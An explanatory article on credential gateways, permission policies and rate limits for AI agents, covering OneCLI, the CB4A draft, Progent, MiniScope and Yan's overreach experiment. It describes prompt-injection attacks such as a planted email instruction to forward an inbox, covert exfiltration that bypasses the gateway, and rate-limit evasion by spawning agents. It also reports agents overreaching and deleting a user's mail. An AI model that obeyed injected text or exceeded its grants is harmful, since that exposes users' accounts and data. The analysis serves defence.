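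A rule can also match the wrong requests. OneCLI's *Policy Rules* includes an example named "Approve large charges", which requires approval for a Stripe payment if its amount field contains the text "10000". Stripe counts dollar amounts in cents, so the rule catches a charge of $100, and also one of $1,000, because "100000" contains "10000". It misses a charge of $200, which Stripe writes as "20000". A text match can't enforce a spending limit, despite the rule's name.

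Control is even coarser for a service without a tool catalogue. Users store the service's key as a "secret", which they can restrict to a host and certain paths. A grant for the secret covers every request that matches. Only an organisation rule or the service itself can limit what the agent does there, such as allowing it to read but not delete.

### Forwarding requests, minting tokens and handing over keys

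Agent Vault never gives the agent a real credential, but a broker between agents and accounts can work in other ways. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), an internet draft, compares three designs. Internet drafts are proposals that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards.

| Design | What the agent holds | Added delay | Services it fits |
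|---|---|---|---|
| Forward each request through a proxy | A token for the gateway only | A second network hop on every request | Any |
| Mint a short-lived token | A real token that lasts seconds to minutes | One exchange for each token | Those that can issue short-lived tokens, including AWS, Google Cloud, Azure and GitHub |
| Hand over the real key and revoke it later | The real key, until revocation | None | Any in principle, but revocation depends on the service |

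To get a minted token, the agent sends a signed request that specifies the service, operation, resource and duration. In Hartman's example, an agent asks for a 60-second token to post to an engineering channel on Slack. If the policy allows this, the broker creates a token limited to those permissions, as far as the service supports such limits. The agent then uses the token to call the service directly. It can't renew the token and has to prove its identity again when the token expires.

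Hartman recommends minting tokens wherever a service supports it. The broker then handles one exchange per token instead of every request, so it is less likely to become a bottleneck, and if it fails, agents that already have tokens aren't immediately interrupted. A proxy has the further drawback that it must parse each service's request format. Hartman accepts handing over the real key only for old services with no alternative, because the key stays valid indefinitely if revocation fails.

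Posta considers this recommendation backward for most companies. A minted token is still a real credential in the agent's memory, and anyone who steals it can use it until it expires. Hartman's remedy, DPoP, works only if the service checks the agent's signature on each request, and Posta says most online services don't. For services that don't support DPoP, Hartman also falls back on a proxy, which checks the signature before adding the real credential.

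Posta's employer sells a gateway that works by forwarding, so he has a stake in preferring that method. But he is probably right when the goal is to limit what an agent can do with a user's accounts, also because requests made with a minted token don't pass through the broker. The broker can't count those requests or hold a single deletion for approval, and it can't make the token narrower than the service's own scopes. With Gmail, an agent that only needs to archive would again receive a token that can send mail. Minting makes more sense on cloud platforms, where permissions are finer and traffic is heavier.

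Vinay Thakker of the technology company KloudStax, interviewed in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, recommends that the gateway obtain a short-lived credential for each call and attach it before forwarding the request. The agent then has no credential that the service would accept, and any credential stolen from the gateway soon stops working.

Hartman's CB4A draft expired on 30 September 2026 and appears to have no successor. The IETF's record shows a single version, dated 29 March 2026, which an individual submitted without the IETF's endorsement. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) covers related ground, but it is a separate proposal that the IETF hasn't endorsed either. Developers can therefore use CB4A as an analysis of the choices, but not as a standard.

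### Separating the decision from the secrets

In Hartman's design, the broker has two main components. The decision component checks the agent's request against the policy and has no access to secrets. The delivery component can access the secrets, but it makes no policy decisions and acts only when it receives a signed approval from the decision component.

The decision component is the more exposed of the two because it reads input from agents that an attacker may control. A flaw in how it processes that input could let the attacker take it over, so the secrets are stored elsewhere.

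Hartman's claim that "compromise of one does not yield the other" is true of the secrets but too optimistic about access. An attacker who controls both the decision component and one agent could sign approvals for that agent and collect one short-lived token after another. The separation helps even less if the attacker takes over the delivery component, since the credentials pass through it. This is the only one of the draft's eleven threats that Hartman rates as critical.

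The draft also requires the decision component to ignore, when deciding, any reason the agent attaches to its request, such as "post weekly standup summary". Hartman concludes that a hijacked agent gains nothing by writing a persuasive reason. But when a request needs human approval, the approver sees the reason and may be persuaded by it.

Hartman also puts the activity log outside the control of either component, so an attacker who takes over one can't erase the evidence. If the log or the decision component stops working, the broker issues no new credentials. Stopping is safer than continuing unchecked, but it gives people a reason to build an unofficial way around the broker, which Hartman lists as a threat. The draft therefore includes an official emergency route that requires two people, expires after 30 minutes by default and leads to a review.

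Agent Vault's gateway both checks the rules and decrypts the credentials, although the dashboard and agent containers are separate from it. Checking the rules first protects against a hijacked agent that sends a forbidden request, but not against an attacker who takes over the gateway.

### Traffic that avoids the gateway

A gateway can apply rules only to requests that pass through it. NanoClaw's containers have a proxy setting that sends requests through the gateway, but a program can ignore it and open its own connection. That connection would succeed because the containers have ordinary internet access by default.

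A hijacked agent that bypasses the gateway can't use Maria's Gmail account, because it has only a placeholder, which Google would reject. It could still use any other credential it finds, for instance in a project folder that Maria has shared with it. It could also read her mail through the gateway and send the contents to an attacker over a connection that bypasses the gateway. A minted token is riskier than a placeholder, because it is a real credential that the agent can use outside the gateway.

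The owner can stop agents from bypassing the gateway by having the network block every other route. NanoClaw's optional egress lockdown setting puts agents on an internal network whose only path to the internet is the gateway. The agents lack the system privileges to change this network, and NanoClaw doesn't start an agent if it can't set the network up. On a machine without containers, the owner needs equivalent firewall rules. Hartman also suggests checking each service's own logs for requests that didn't come through the gateway, since these could reveal a route that the network rules missed.

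NanoClaw has a separate check for stray credentials. It shares additional folders with a container only if the owner has created a list of permitted ones. Even then, it refuses to share locations that commonly hold secrets, such as the folders for SSH keys (used to log in to servers) and Amazon cloud credentials. A key saved in an ordinary document would get past this check.

Forcing all traffic through the gateway doesn't stop a leak if the gateway forwards requests to any website. An attacker's site needs no credential from Maria, so the rules have to block unknown destinations. In OneCLI, the default for requests that match no rule can be "allow" or "block". Thakker recommends starting with no network access and adding exact addresses as the agent needs them.

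Even a short list of approved addresses leaves gaps. Thakker notes that these lists often include public software libraries, because coding agents install packages from them, and advises companies to point agents to an internal copy instead. A simple request to an approved site can also carry stolen data in its web address. Thakker doesn't trust inspection to catch this, since an attacker needs only one version that the filter misses. He prefers a rule that an agent that has read untrusted text can't send data out or do anything consequential without approval. That rule would cover nearly every task for an agent that reads email, so it could produce many approval requests.

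### Credentials added to the wrong request

A gateway that adds a credential to whatever request it receives is a confused deputy, the security term for a program with broad authority that someone with less authority can get to act for them. The problem is older than AI agents. Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* describes a flaw in Microsoft Defender for Cloud that two instructors at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reported in 2024. Defender had broad access to many customers' cloud accounts, and under certain conditions it could disclose one customer's security findings to outsiders.

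An early version of OneCLI's gateway kept keys safe from theft but let an agent do whatever a key allowed. In *What a Credential Vault Can and Can't Do for AI Agent Security*, Fishner acknowledged that if an agent had access to Stripe, the gateway would add the Stripe key to every request the agent sent there. A charge that the model had invented would go through like any other. Fishner said that rate limits and approvals would have to deal with misuse, and OneCLI has since added both.

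Separate rules for each agent are the main safeguard. If Maria's mail sorter isn't allowed to use Stripe, the gateway won't add the Stripe key to its requests, even if her accounting agent uses the same gateway and is allowed to make charges. This works only if the gateway identifies the agent correctly. Anyone who copies an agent's access token and can reach the gateway can send requests as that agent. The thief can still do only what the agent's rules allow, and Maria can revoke the token without replacing her keys at Google or Stripe.

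NanoClaw gives each group of agents one identity, so agents in the same group share permissions. A hijacked research agent could send email if another agent in its group needs to send email. Maria should therefore avoid grouping agents with very different jobs.

As with a shared account, Google may see only Maria's connection, whichever agent made the request, so she has to rely on the gateway's log to tell the agents apart. If someone deletes or alters that log, she may be unable to establish which agent acted.

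Rules for each agent can't identify a bad request that looks like a permitted one. If Maria allows an agent to reply to customers, the gateway adds her token to a reply even if it contains another customer's address. Thakker describes an attack exercise in which a hijacked support agent leaks customer records a few at a time in its ordinary replies. Neither the destination nor the operation would break a rule. Someone would have to notice what the replies contained, or the rules would have to keep the agent from reading other customers' records.

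### Secrets in one place

A gateway keeps a user's keys in one place instead of scattered across agents, so an attacker who breaks into it may get them all. Posta says his own company's system, which stores every user's tokens in a database, "created a high-value target". Newer login protocols that replace individual consent screens with a company-wide policy don't remove this problem, because the gateway still has to store the resulting tokens between requests.

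Hartman's example of the danger is LiteLLM, a gateway that companies use to reach AI models from many providers, and which may hold a key for each. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Both versions contained a program that searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys and environment variables, which often hold API keys. It sent what it found to an internet address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The company told anyone who had installed either version to replace every credential on the machine.

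The attackers got in through LiteLLM's release process. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, believe the source was Trivy, a security scanner that had already been compromised. LiteLLM hadn't pinned the version of Trivy it used, so the process ran a malicious one. The scanner ran in the same environment as the steps that publish new releases, so it could read the permanent publishing credentials in the environment variables, even though it didn't need them.

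Hartman concludes that concentrating long-lived credentials in one process makes a compromise catastrophic. He cites an estimate that attackers stole more than 300 GB of data affecting about 500,000 corporate identities, but that figure covers their whole campaign, not LiteLLM alone. The LiteLLM incident only partly supports his conclusion. Customers who ran the official gateway image were unaffected because it used fixed versions of its components. The malicious code collected secrets from any machine that installed the package, including machines that used LiteLLM only as a component of another program. A company that ran the gateway from the malicious package could still have lost the keys to all its providers at once. The clearest case of harmful concentration is LiteLLM's release process, where one compromised tool could reach the credentials used to publish the package to all users.

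The usual defence is to store credentials separately. Hartman would keep long-lived credentials in a vault protected by dedicated hardware and accessible only to the delivery component, which would fetch a credential, use it and immediately erase it from memory. Posta describes a stricter design in which the gateway stores encrypted tokens but can't decrypt them alone. The master key stays in a separate key-management service, and another component must authorise each decryption. A stolen copy of the database would be useless, and an attacker inside the gateway would have to request tokens one by one, giving the owner a chance to notice. Posta acknowledges that this design doesn't prevent every leak.

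Agent Vault's encryption gives less protection. The open-source version of OneCLI can take its encryption key from an environment variable, one of the places the LiteLLM malware searched. Malware that obtained both the key and the database could decrypt everything. Fishner also concedes that an attacker with full control of the machine can read credentials from the gateway's memory as it uses them. OneCLI can avoid storing credentials on the gateway's server by fetching them from the password manager Bitwarden when it needs them, but such an attacker could still read them from memory.

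Hartman maintains that his design has the same security properties on a laptop as in a large company. Thakker disagrees, arguing that a vault on the same host as the agent only moves the secret. Thakker's view seems too strong when the agent is confined to a container, because the agent can't read the gateway's files or memory unless it breaks out. But Thakker is right about malware on the computer itself, as in the LiteLLM case.

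NanoClaw installs the gateway on the same computer by default, but it also supports one on another machine. It installs fixed versions of OneCLI's software rather than automatically taking the latest, so a malicious release is less likely to be installed within minutes of publication. A second machine would protect Maria better. If she doesn't want to maintain one, she can still reduce what a thief would find by connecting only the accounts her agents use and disconnecting them when the work is done.

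## Deciding what each agent may do

A gateway enforces any policy it is given, even a bad one. Policies for agents are hard to write because nobody knows in advance which steps an agent will take. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list in a certain email. At first, the only clear step is to find that email. The list turns out to require posting a summary of the user's recent mail to the user's Slack account. A policy that allowed only the search would stop the agent there, but one broad enough for any to-do list would also let the agent follow an instruction hidden in one of the recent emails and forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

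Agents don't reliably limit themselves to the access they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. An audit in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that common frameworks for building agents control by default which tools an agent has, but don't check whether each use of a tool is authorised. Without that check, an agent with an email tool can send any message to anyone.

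*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several ways a policy can be narrow: in the tools an agent can see, whether the current step requires the tool, the details of the request (such as the recipient or amount), how much data comes back, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. It recommends measuring how many attacks a policy prevents, how often it refuses legitimate requests, and how much work it causes the user. If only prevented attacks counted, a policy that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

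### Policies for two agents

Suppose Maria has a research agent that gathers sources for a report, and a mail agent that archives newsletters and answers simple messages. Their policies might look like this:

```
research agent
  web:    read any public page         allow
  files:  read and write in "Report"   allow
  anything else                        never
  limit:  300 pages an hour
  ends:   Friday at 18:00

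mail agent
  Gmail:  search and read              allow
  Gmail:  archive                      allow, up to 50 messages a day
  Gmail:  send                         ask Maria
  anything else                        never
  ends:   in 30 days
```

The research agent reads web pages written by strangers, and one of those pages may hijack it. A hijacker could ruin the files in the "Report" folder or leak them in a web request, so Maria shouldn't keep anything confidential there. The mail agent also reads text from strangers and can see much more private material, so it has no web access and can't send anything without her approval. A hijacker could still make it archive a security warning before she sees it.

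If one agent could both read Maria's mail and access the web, a malicious email could make it leak her mail through the web, which neither agent can do alone.

Maria can write part of this in existing products. A OneCLI grant can list the Gmail tools, and an organisation rule can restrict a file connection to certain folders. But OneCLI's documentation lists time-limited access as "coming soon", so she would have to remove the grants herself.

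### Rules from a person or from the task

Maria wrote these policies by hand, which works if she knows what each agent will need. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) objects that writing correct policies takes security expertise, and that fixed rules seldom cover everything an agent turns out to need. Handwritten rules work better for permanent prohibitions, such as "never change my mail filters", because these prohibitions don't depend on the task.

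Software can also derive a policy from the task description. Companies usually give employees permissions according to their role, because nobody has time to adjust them for every assignment. An agent's assignment arrives as text, so a program can work out the permissions each time. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), which grew out of a course project, concludes that this is feasible. But the description may be too vague to show which permissions the agent needs, as with the to-do list.

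### Progent: rules on tools and their details

Progent combines a policy derived from the task with updates as the agent works. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. For the to-do list, the policy ends up like this:

```
allow search_emails   when sender = "alice@gmail.com"
                       and subject = "TODOs for the week"
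allow get_slack_info
allow read_emails     when recent = 20
allow send_slack_msg  when to = "alice"
```

It reaches that form in steps.

1. A model reads the user's request and writes a policy that allows only the search for that one email.
2. The agent finds the list. The model proposes adding the tools for reading recent mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack. This gives the agent more permissions, so it requires approval.
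3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice". The model restricts posting to that recipient, which takes effect automatically because it only removes permissions.
4. The agent reads the 20 latest emails, one of which tells it to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. No rule allows it to send email, so the attempt fails. If the instruction also fools the model that writes the policy, its proposal to allow email requires approval.
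5. The agent posts the summary to Slack.

Progent uses an SMT solver, rather than a model, to detect policy updates that would expand an agent's permissions. An SMT solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. An update takes effect automatically only if the new policy allows no calls that the old one didn't. In the experiments, 6% of updates failed this test and needed approval.

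Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks with prompt injections, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. The agents completed about as many tasks as without it.

These figures are weak evidence about the solver, because the researchers configured Progent to approve every expansion automatically, simulating a careless user. The low attack rates mainly show that the model wrote sensible policies and that injections rarely fooled it. When the first policy stayed unchanged, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2.5% of the time. None succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness.

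Other researchers have since tested Progent. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model to rewrite each injection repeatedly, based only on whether the last version had worked. Five defences had almost completely stopped the original attacks on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but the rewritten attacks got past all of them except Progent. Most of the ten defences in the study either let attacks through or considerably reduced the agents' ability to complete tasks.

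Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, found a much larger gap. Their attacks don't require the agent to do anything new. In one case, an agent settling a dispute over a damaged item has been told by the user to take the refund amount from the order record, which lists $899.99 as authorised. The buyer's evidence falsely gives the authorised amount as $1,074.99. The agent needs the refund tool anyway, so limiting which tools it may use doesn't stop it from paying too much.

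| Type of attack | Success without Progent | Success with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Injected tasks, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Injected tasks, Agent Security Bench | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| False information about the user's own task | 17.0% | 15.4% |

Progent can restrict an amount, but someone must know the correct amount before the agent reads the attacker's text. Precise requests help by supplying such details in advance. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and left the agent to do whatever a document said. If Maria asks for "a summary of this week's mail in my Slack", a program can write a much tighter policy than if she asks the agent to handle her to-do list.

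### MiniScope: the smallest permissions for a plan

MiniScope derives permissions from the agent's plan instead of the user's request. The agent submits the operations it intends to carry out, and MiniScope looks up which of the service's OAuth scopes permit each one. It then chooses the set of scopes that covers the plan at the lowest total cost:

minimise Σ cost(s) · x(s), so that at least one chosen scope covers each operation

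Here x(s) is 1 if MiniScope chooses scope s and 0 if it doesn't, and the formula weights each scope by the number of operations it permits. This is an integer linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately doesn't always give the lowest total, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

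If the user hasn't already granted the chosen scopes, MiniScope prompts them to allow the scopes always, once, for this session or not at all. It then checks every call and adds the real credential, as a gateway does. Suppose the user asks for a reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete that email afterwards. Once the agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope prompts the user to grant full access to Gmail. The user may notice that this doesn't fit the request and refuse. But if they had already chosen "always allow" for full access, MiniScope would not prompt them.

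Zhu and colleagues measured how small MiniScope's permissions are, but not how many attacks it stops or how many tasks agents complete under it. When they had models choose the scopes, the best commercial models matched MiniScope's choice 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18–60% of requests needed the user's confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

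The smallest set of scopes can still be too broad, because MiniScope can't divide a scope. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 11 apps connected to Google accounts and concludes that Google's scopes are too coarse for what such apps need, so the apps fetch extra data and filter it themselves. MiniScope also doesn't prevent calls the user didn't intend if they fall within a granted scope, so an agent with permission to send Maria's reply can send it to the wrong person.

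There may not be a single smallest set of permissions for a task. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) analysed the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. An agent can use either of two scopes to read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. One permits 286 operations across 10 services, including changes to data, while the other permits 565 across 27 services but is read-only. Neither scope contains the other. MiniScope would choose the first because it permits fewer operations, although many users would probably prefer an agent that can't change anything.

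Xu generated tasks from Google's tables and from those for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's mail, files and company directories. Xu found no unique smallest set of permissions for 3.2% of the Google tasks and about 30–33% of the Microsoft Graph tasks. Real agents may meet this problem more or less often, because their tasks may differ from the generated ones. Xu recommends showing the alternative sets to whoever approves the permissions.

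### Yan's experiment with standing rules

Progent and MiniScope both prompt the user when an agent needs more access. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether users are better protected from overreach if they set rules before the agent starts.

The experiment took place in August 2026 with 113 adults in the United States who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant for a day in which it sorted mail, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. It attempted 18 actions. The user's requests required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for. The assistant tried to:

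- call the airport to confirm the flight
- add $12 travel insurance
- buy a $25 lounge pass
- permanently delete an old work timesheet
- post publicly that the user was travelling
- read recent bank transactions
- read private messages

One group approved or rejected every action. In a second group, a model had already reviewed the actions and allowed 8 of them, and participants decided the other 10, including every action that overreached. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each category, they chose whether the assistant could act automatically, had to ask first or could never act. Five harmless actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

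| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when participants were asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Decisions per person during the day | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-reviewed arrangement, but that difference wasn't reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the required actions through. Standing rules reduced interruptions, but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

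The main reason is that most rules left the decision to the participants. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Under the "ask" rules, 199 of the 245 attempts at overreach went to the participants, who approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so participants had personally approved about 90% of the overreach that went through.

Participants had some reason to choose "ask". Three of the four categories included both required actions and overreach, so "allow" could permit overreach and "never" could block required actions. Before the task, Yan had asked participants about two examples in each category. In 66 of the 140 cases, a participant answered differently for the two examples, and 53 of those cases ended in an "ask" rule. But the breadth of the categories can't fully explain the choice. Every attempt to access private information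 was overreach, so "never" would have blocked no required actions there, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". They didn't know what the assistant would attempt, and may have wanted to decide case by case.

It is less clear why they then approved so much. People who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts in it, so those who did see prompts may have been more permissive from the start. That could explain part of the high approval rate, but not the low overall blocking rate, which includes everything the "never" rules stopped. In 56 cases, participants were asked to approve something they had said before the task that the assistant should never do, and they approved it in 24. Setting a rule may have made people less careful afterwards, but the experiment didn't test this.

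If the third group had approved overreach at the same rate as the first, it would have blocked roughly 61% of it, almost exactly the same share as the first group, which decided everything. Standing rules can't add much protection if four-fifths of them defer the decision.

The experiment had no real consequences, and more specific categories might have produced more decisive rules. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment. Without them, the result was similar, at 25.0 points, but the group had only 16 people. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so users' confidence in their rules is poor evidence that the rules protect them.

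### Matching tools to plain-language rules

Enforcing a rule such as "never delete anything" requires software that recognises which tools delete things. Yan built a classifier that uses a Claude model to label each tool based on its name, description and input format. The experiment used fixed labels that Yan had checked, so the classifier's mistakes didn't affect the results.

Yan tested the classifier separately on 100 tools it hadn't seen and compared its answers with labels from three people. It got the main action right for 90.0% of tools and the complete set of action labels right for 69.0%. The sample was chosen to include many difficult tools, so accuracy on ordinary ones may be higher. In a simulation on all 120 labelled tools, "never" rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% that they shouldn't have.

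Sending uncertain cases to the user helped only slightly, because the classifier often gave wrong answers with high confidence. It also assesses what a tool can do in general, not what a particular request would do. Yan didn't test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions. He concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

### How allow-rules widen

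A system can also build a policy from what the user has allowed before, as in several research designs Yan describes. Conleash reuses an approval only for the same tool and within set limits on its inputs. Janus turns one decision into a broader rule, but in tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case didn't always suit the next. Yan suggests that if a user repeatedly approves messages to one person, the system could offer a rule for that recipient and keep asking about new ones. This seems safer than a general rule, but past approvals may be mistakes. A system that learned from Yan's third group would have allowed most of the overreach.

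Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already write such rules. The agent runs commands on the user's computer, and an allow-rule lets certain commands run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created at least one such rule by June 2026. It reports that 5% allow any command, and another 43% have rules that allow any program in a language such as Python. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

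A rule that lets the agent run Python allows nearly everything in practice, because a Python program can delete files, read stored keys and send data over the internet. The rule may look narrow, and a user might add it after approving a few harmless scripts. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% refer to all active users or only to those with a rule, so the share of active users who had given the agent almost unlimited permission to run commands could be about half or about a quarter.

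The figures suggest that policies often get looser with use. Users notice a missing permission much sooner than an excessive one, so they have many more occasions to add a rule than to remove one. However, the figures don't show how much harm the rules caused, and Anthropic published them to justify replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer.

### Company defaults and personal rules

Organisations and vendors can set limits before anyone is impatient to finish a task. Progent lets an organisation, a developer and a user each write permanent rules. These three levels are ranked by priority, and a lower level can't allow what a higher one forbids. OneCLI's organisation rules work similarly.

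In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated reviewer the default mode on several plans, partly because of a test with 1,053 people. In this mode, Claude Code ignores allow-rules broad enough to run any program but still applies specific ones. The broad rules apply again if the user switches to another mode. Company administrators can set the mode for everyone and add actions the reviewer must never approve.

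But vendors' own defaults are sometimes too broad. Zhu and colleagues found six cases in which connectors for ChatGPT or Claude requested more access than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised only for reading mail, but it requested permission to change and delete mail too. Vendors have a reason to ask for too much access, because they want their products to work without errors. An organisation has a different problem, because it doesn't know what each agent will be used for. A ban on sending email would suit Maria's research agent but make her mail agent much less useful.

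Yan's experiment suggests that protection shouldn't depend on users writing decisive rules unaided. It didn't test rules set by an organisation, so it can't show that those work better. Organisations and vendors should probably forbid by default the actions that few agents need, such as permanent deletion or changes to mail filters. Each agent's policy can then be narrower, and users should be able to tighten it freely but loosen it only for a specific operation.

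People who run their own agents often have no organisation to set limits for them. They can start with read-only access and choose "never" for anything the task clearly doesn't require, even if "ask" feels like the cautious choice. "Ask" makes more sense for actions the agent sometimes needs and the user can judge from the approval prompt, such as sending a reply when the prompt shows its recipient and text.

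## Rate limits and the damage they still allow

Maria's policy lets her mail agent archive up to 50 messages a day. A cap like this is useful because a program can send thousands of requests before its user checks on it. But a cap doesn't make any single request safer. Its value depends on how much harm the agent can do before someone steps in, which is often far more than a user would expect from the cap.

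### Fixed windows, sliding windows and token buckets

The simplest way to enforce a rate limit is a fixed window. The gateway divides time into equal periods, such as clock hours, and counts each agent's requests in each period.

1. When a request arrives, the gateway checks whether a new window has begun. If so, it resets the count to zero.
2. If the count is below the limit, the gateway adds one and forwards the request.
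3. Otherwise it refuses that request and all later ones until the window ends.

A rate limit that counts requests in fixed windows allows bursts at the boundary between windows. Under a limit of three an hour, an agent can send three requests at 5:59 and three more at 6:00, which is six in about a minute, without exceeding the limit in either hour.

A sliding window removes this weakness by counting back from each new request. The gateway forwards the request only if the agent has sent fewer than three in the previous 60 minutes. Cloudflare offers both methods in its gateway for AI traffic. According to Waygate, a Python library for rate limits, an exact sliding window is the most accurate method but needs the most memory, because it has to store the arrival time of every recent request.

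A token bucket holds at most *b* tokens and refills at a steady rate *r*, without using time windows. The tokens are units of allowance, not access tokens.

```
on each request:
    tokens = min(b, tokens + r × time since the last request)
    if tokens ≥ 1:
        tokens = tokens − 1
        forward the request
    else:
        refuse the request (429)
```

A Rust version on Docs.rs works this way, and uses the refill rate to calculate how long the program should wait. The bucket's size limits how much an agent can do at once, and the refill rate limits how much it can do in the long run. In an example from Commvault's *Controlling API requests with a rate limiter policy*, a program can send 50 requests immediately and then 10 a second. That allows up to 650 requests in the first minute.

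OneCLI's documentation describes its limits as a number of requests per window but doesn't specify whether the windows are fixed or sliding. It is safer to assume they are fixed, which allows more requests.

### How much an agent can do before someone notices

Suppose a limit allows *N* requests per window of length *W*, one request can affect up to *k* items, and someone stops the agent after time *T*. The most items the agent can affect is:

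- **Fixed window:** k × N × (T/W rounded up, plus 1)
- **Sliding window:** k × N × (T/W rounded up)
- **Token bucket:** k × (b + rT)

The first formula includes an extra window because trouble rarely starts exactly when a window does. Eight hours that begin at 5:59 touch nine clock hours, and the agent can use the full limit in each. With a sliding window, the agent can make at most *N* requests in each of the eight hours. With a token bucket, it can use the tokens in the bucket at the start, which number at most *b*, plus any added afterwards.

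The table applies these formulas to a limit of three requests an hour.

| Time until someone stops the agent | Fixed window | Sliding window | Bucket of 3 | Bucket of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 90 minutes | 9 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 8 hours | 27 | 24 | 27 | 25 |

The choice of method makes a large difference if someone notices the problem within minutes, but very little if the agent runs overnight. Over a two-week holiday, three requests an hour add up to about 1,000 under any method. A rate limit gives people time to react, so it works best with an alert that prompts them to.

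Stopping the agent also may not be immediate. In the agent gateway from AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, an administrator can block all matching requests by setting a limit to zero, but AWS's *Rate limit metrics* says this can take up to 30 seconds to take effect. The gateway also can't limit requests over periods longer than a minute, so the lowest whole-number limit above zero is one request a minute. That allows about 480 requests over eight hours, which is far too many for an operation like deleting mail.

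### Several agents, several counters

These formulas describe one agent with one counter. If five agents can reach the same mailbox and each has its own counter, the total is five times as high. OneCLI counts each agent's requests separately, so a rule that allows three requests an hour lets five agents make a total of 15 an hour.

A hijacker may be able to get around per-agent rate limits. OneCLI's *CLI Reference* suggests that an orchestrator, a program that manages other agents, can create short-lived agents and grant them credentials. If hijacked, it could presumably create a new agent whenever an old one reached its limit. Agents that read untrusted text should therefore not have access to the key used to create agents.

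Companies often run several copies of a gateway to handle more traffic. If each copy keeps its own count, an agent can use the full limit at every one. MuleSoft's gateway software lets all copies share one quota, but this requires shared storage. Limits can also fail when the software can't identify the caller. For example, Waygate by default skips its per-user limit when a request has no user ID.

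Limits also add up when each type of operation has its own counter. OpenClaw limits certain administrative calls to 30 a minute and counts each type of call separately. It describes this limit as "not a security boundary" but a backstop for runaway loops, and separate counters are fine for that purpose. They are less suitable for limiting harm when an agent can do the same damage in several ways.

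The remedy is a second limit on the account itself, which all agents share. Nylas, which sells email software to developers, combines several limits for agents' mailboxes. According to its *Agent Account usage limits*, each mailbox on the free plan can send 200 messages a day, and all of an organisation's mailboxes together can send 3,000 a month. There is also a limit per second, and a message should have no more than 50 recipients.

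A hijacker can still do a lot of damage within these limits. The daily count resets at midnight UTC, so one mailbox could send 200 messages just before midnight and 200 just after. Those 400 messages could reach up to 20,000 people, and sending them would take about 80 seconds at the five messages a second that Nylas allows for live applications. Nylas would probably pause the mailbox if many recipients reported spam or many addresses didn't exist, and the pause lasts until Nylas lifts it. But complaints and bounced messages arrive only after the agent has sent messages.

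### The claim about three emails

When NanoClaw adopted OneCLI's gateway, Cohen cited the deletion of Summer Yue's mail to argue for rate limits. With a limit of three deletions an hour, Cohen wrote, "the damage would have been three emails, not an entire inbox".

This assumes that the limit counts deletions, that each request deletes one message, and that someone stops the agent before the next window. The last assumption is reasonable in Yue's case, because she intervened within minutes. But the incident happened around six o'clock, so if the gateway counted by clock hours, the agent could have deleted six messages, three just before the hour and three just after.

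A bigger problem is that the rule published with the claim counts requests rather than deletions. It allows three requests an hour to gmail.googleapis.com, whatever the operation, so a bulk change to hundreds of messages counts the same as a single search.

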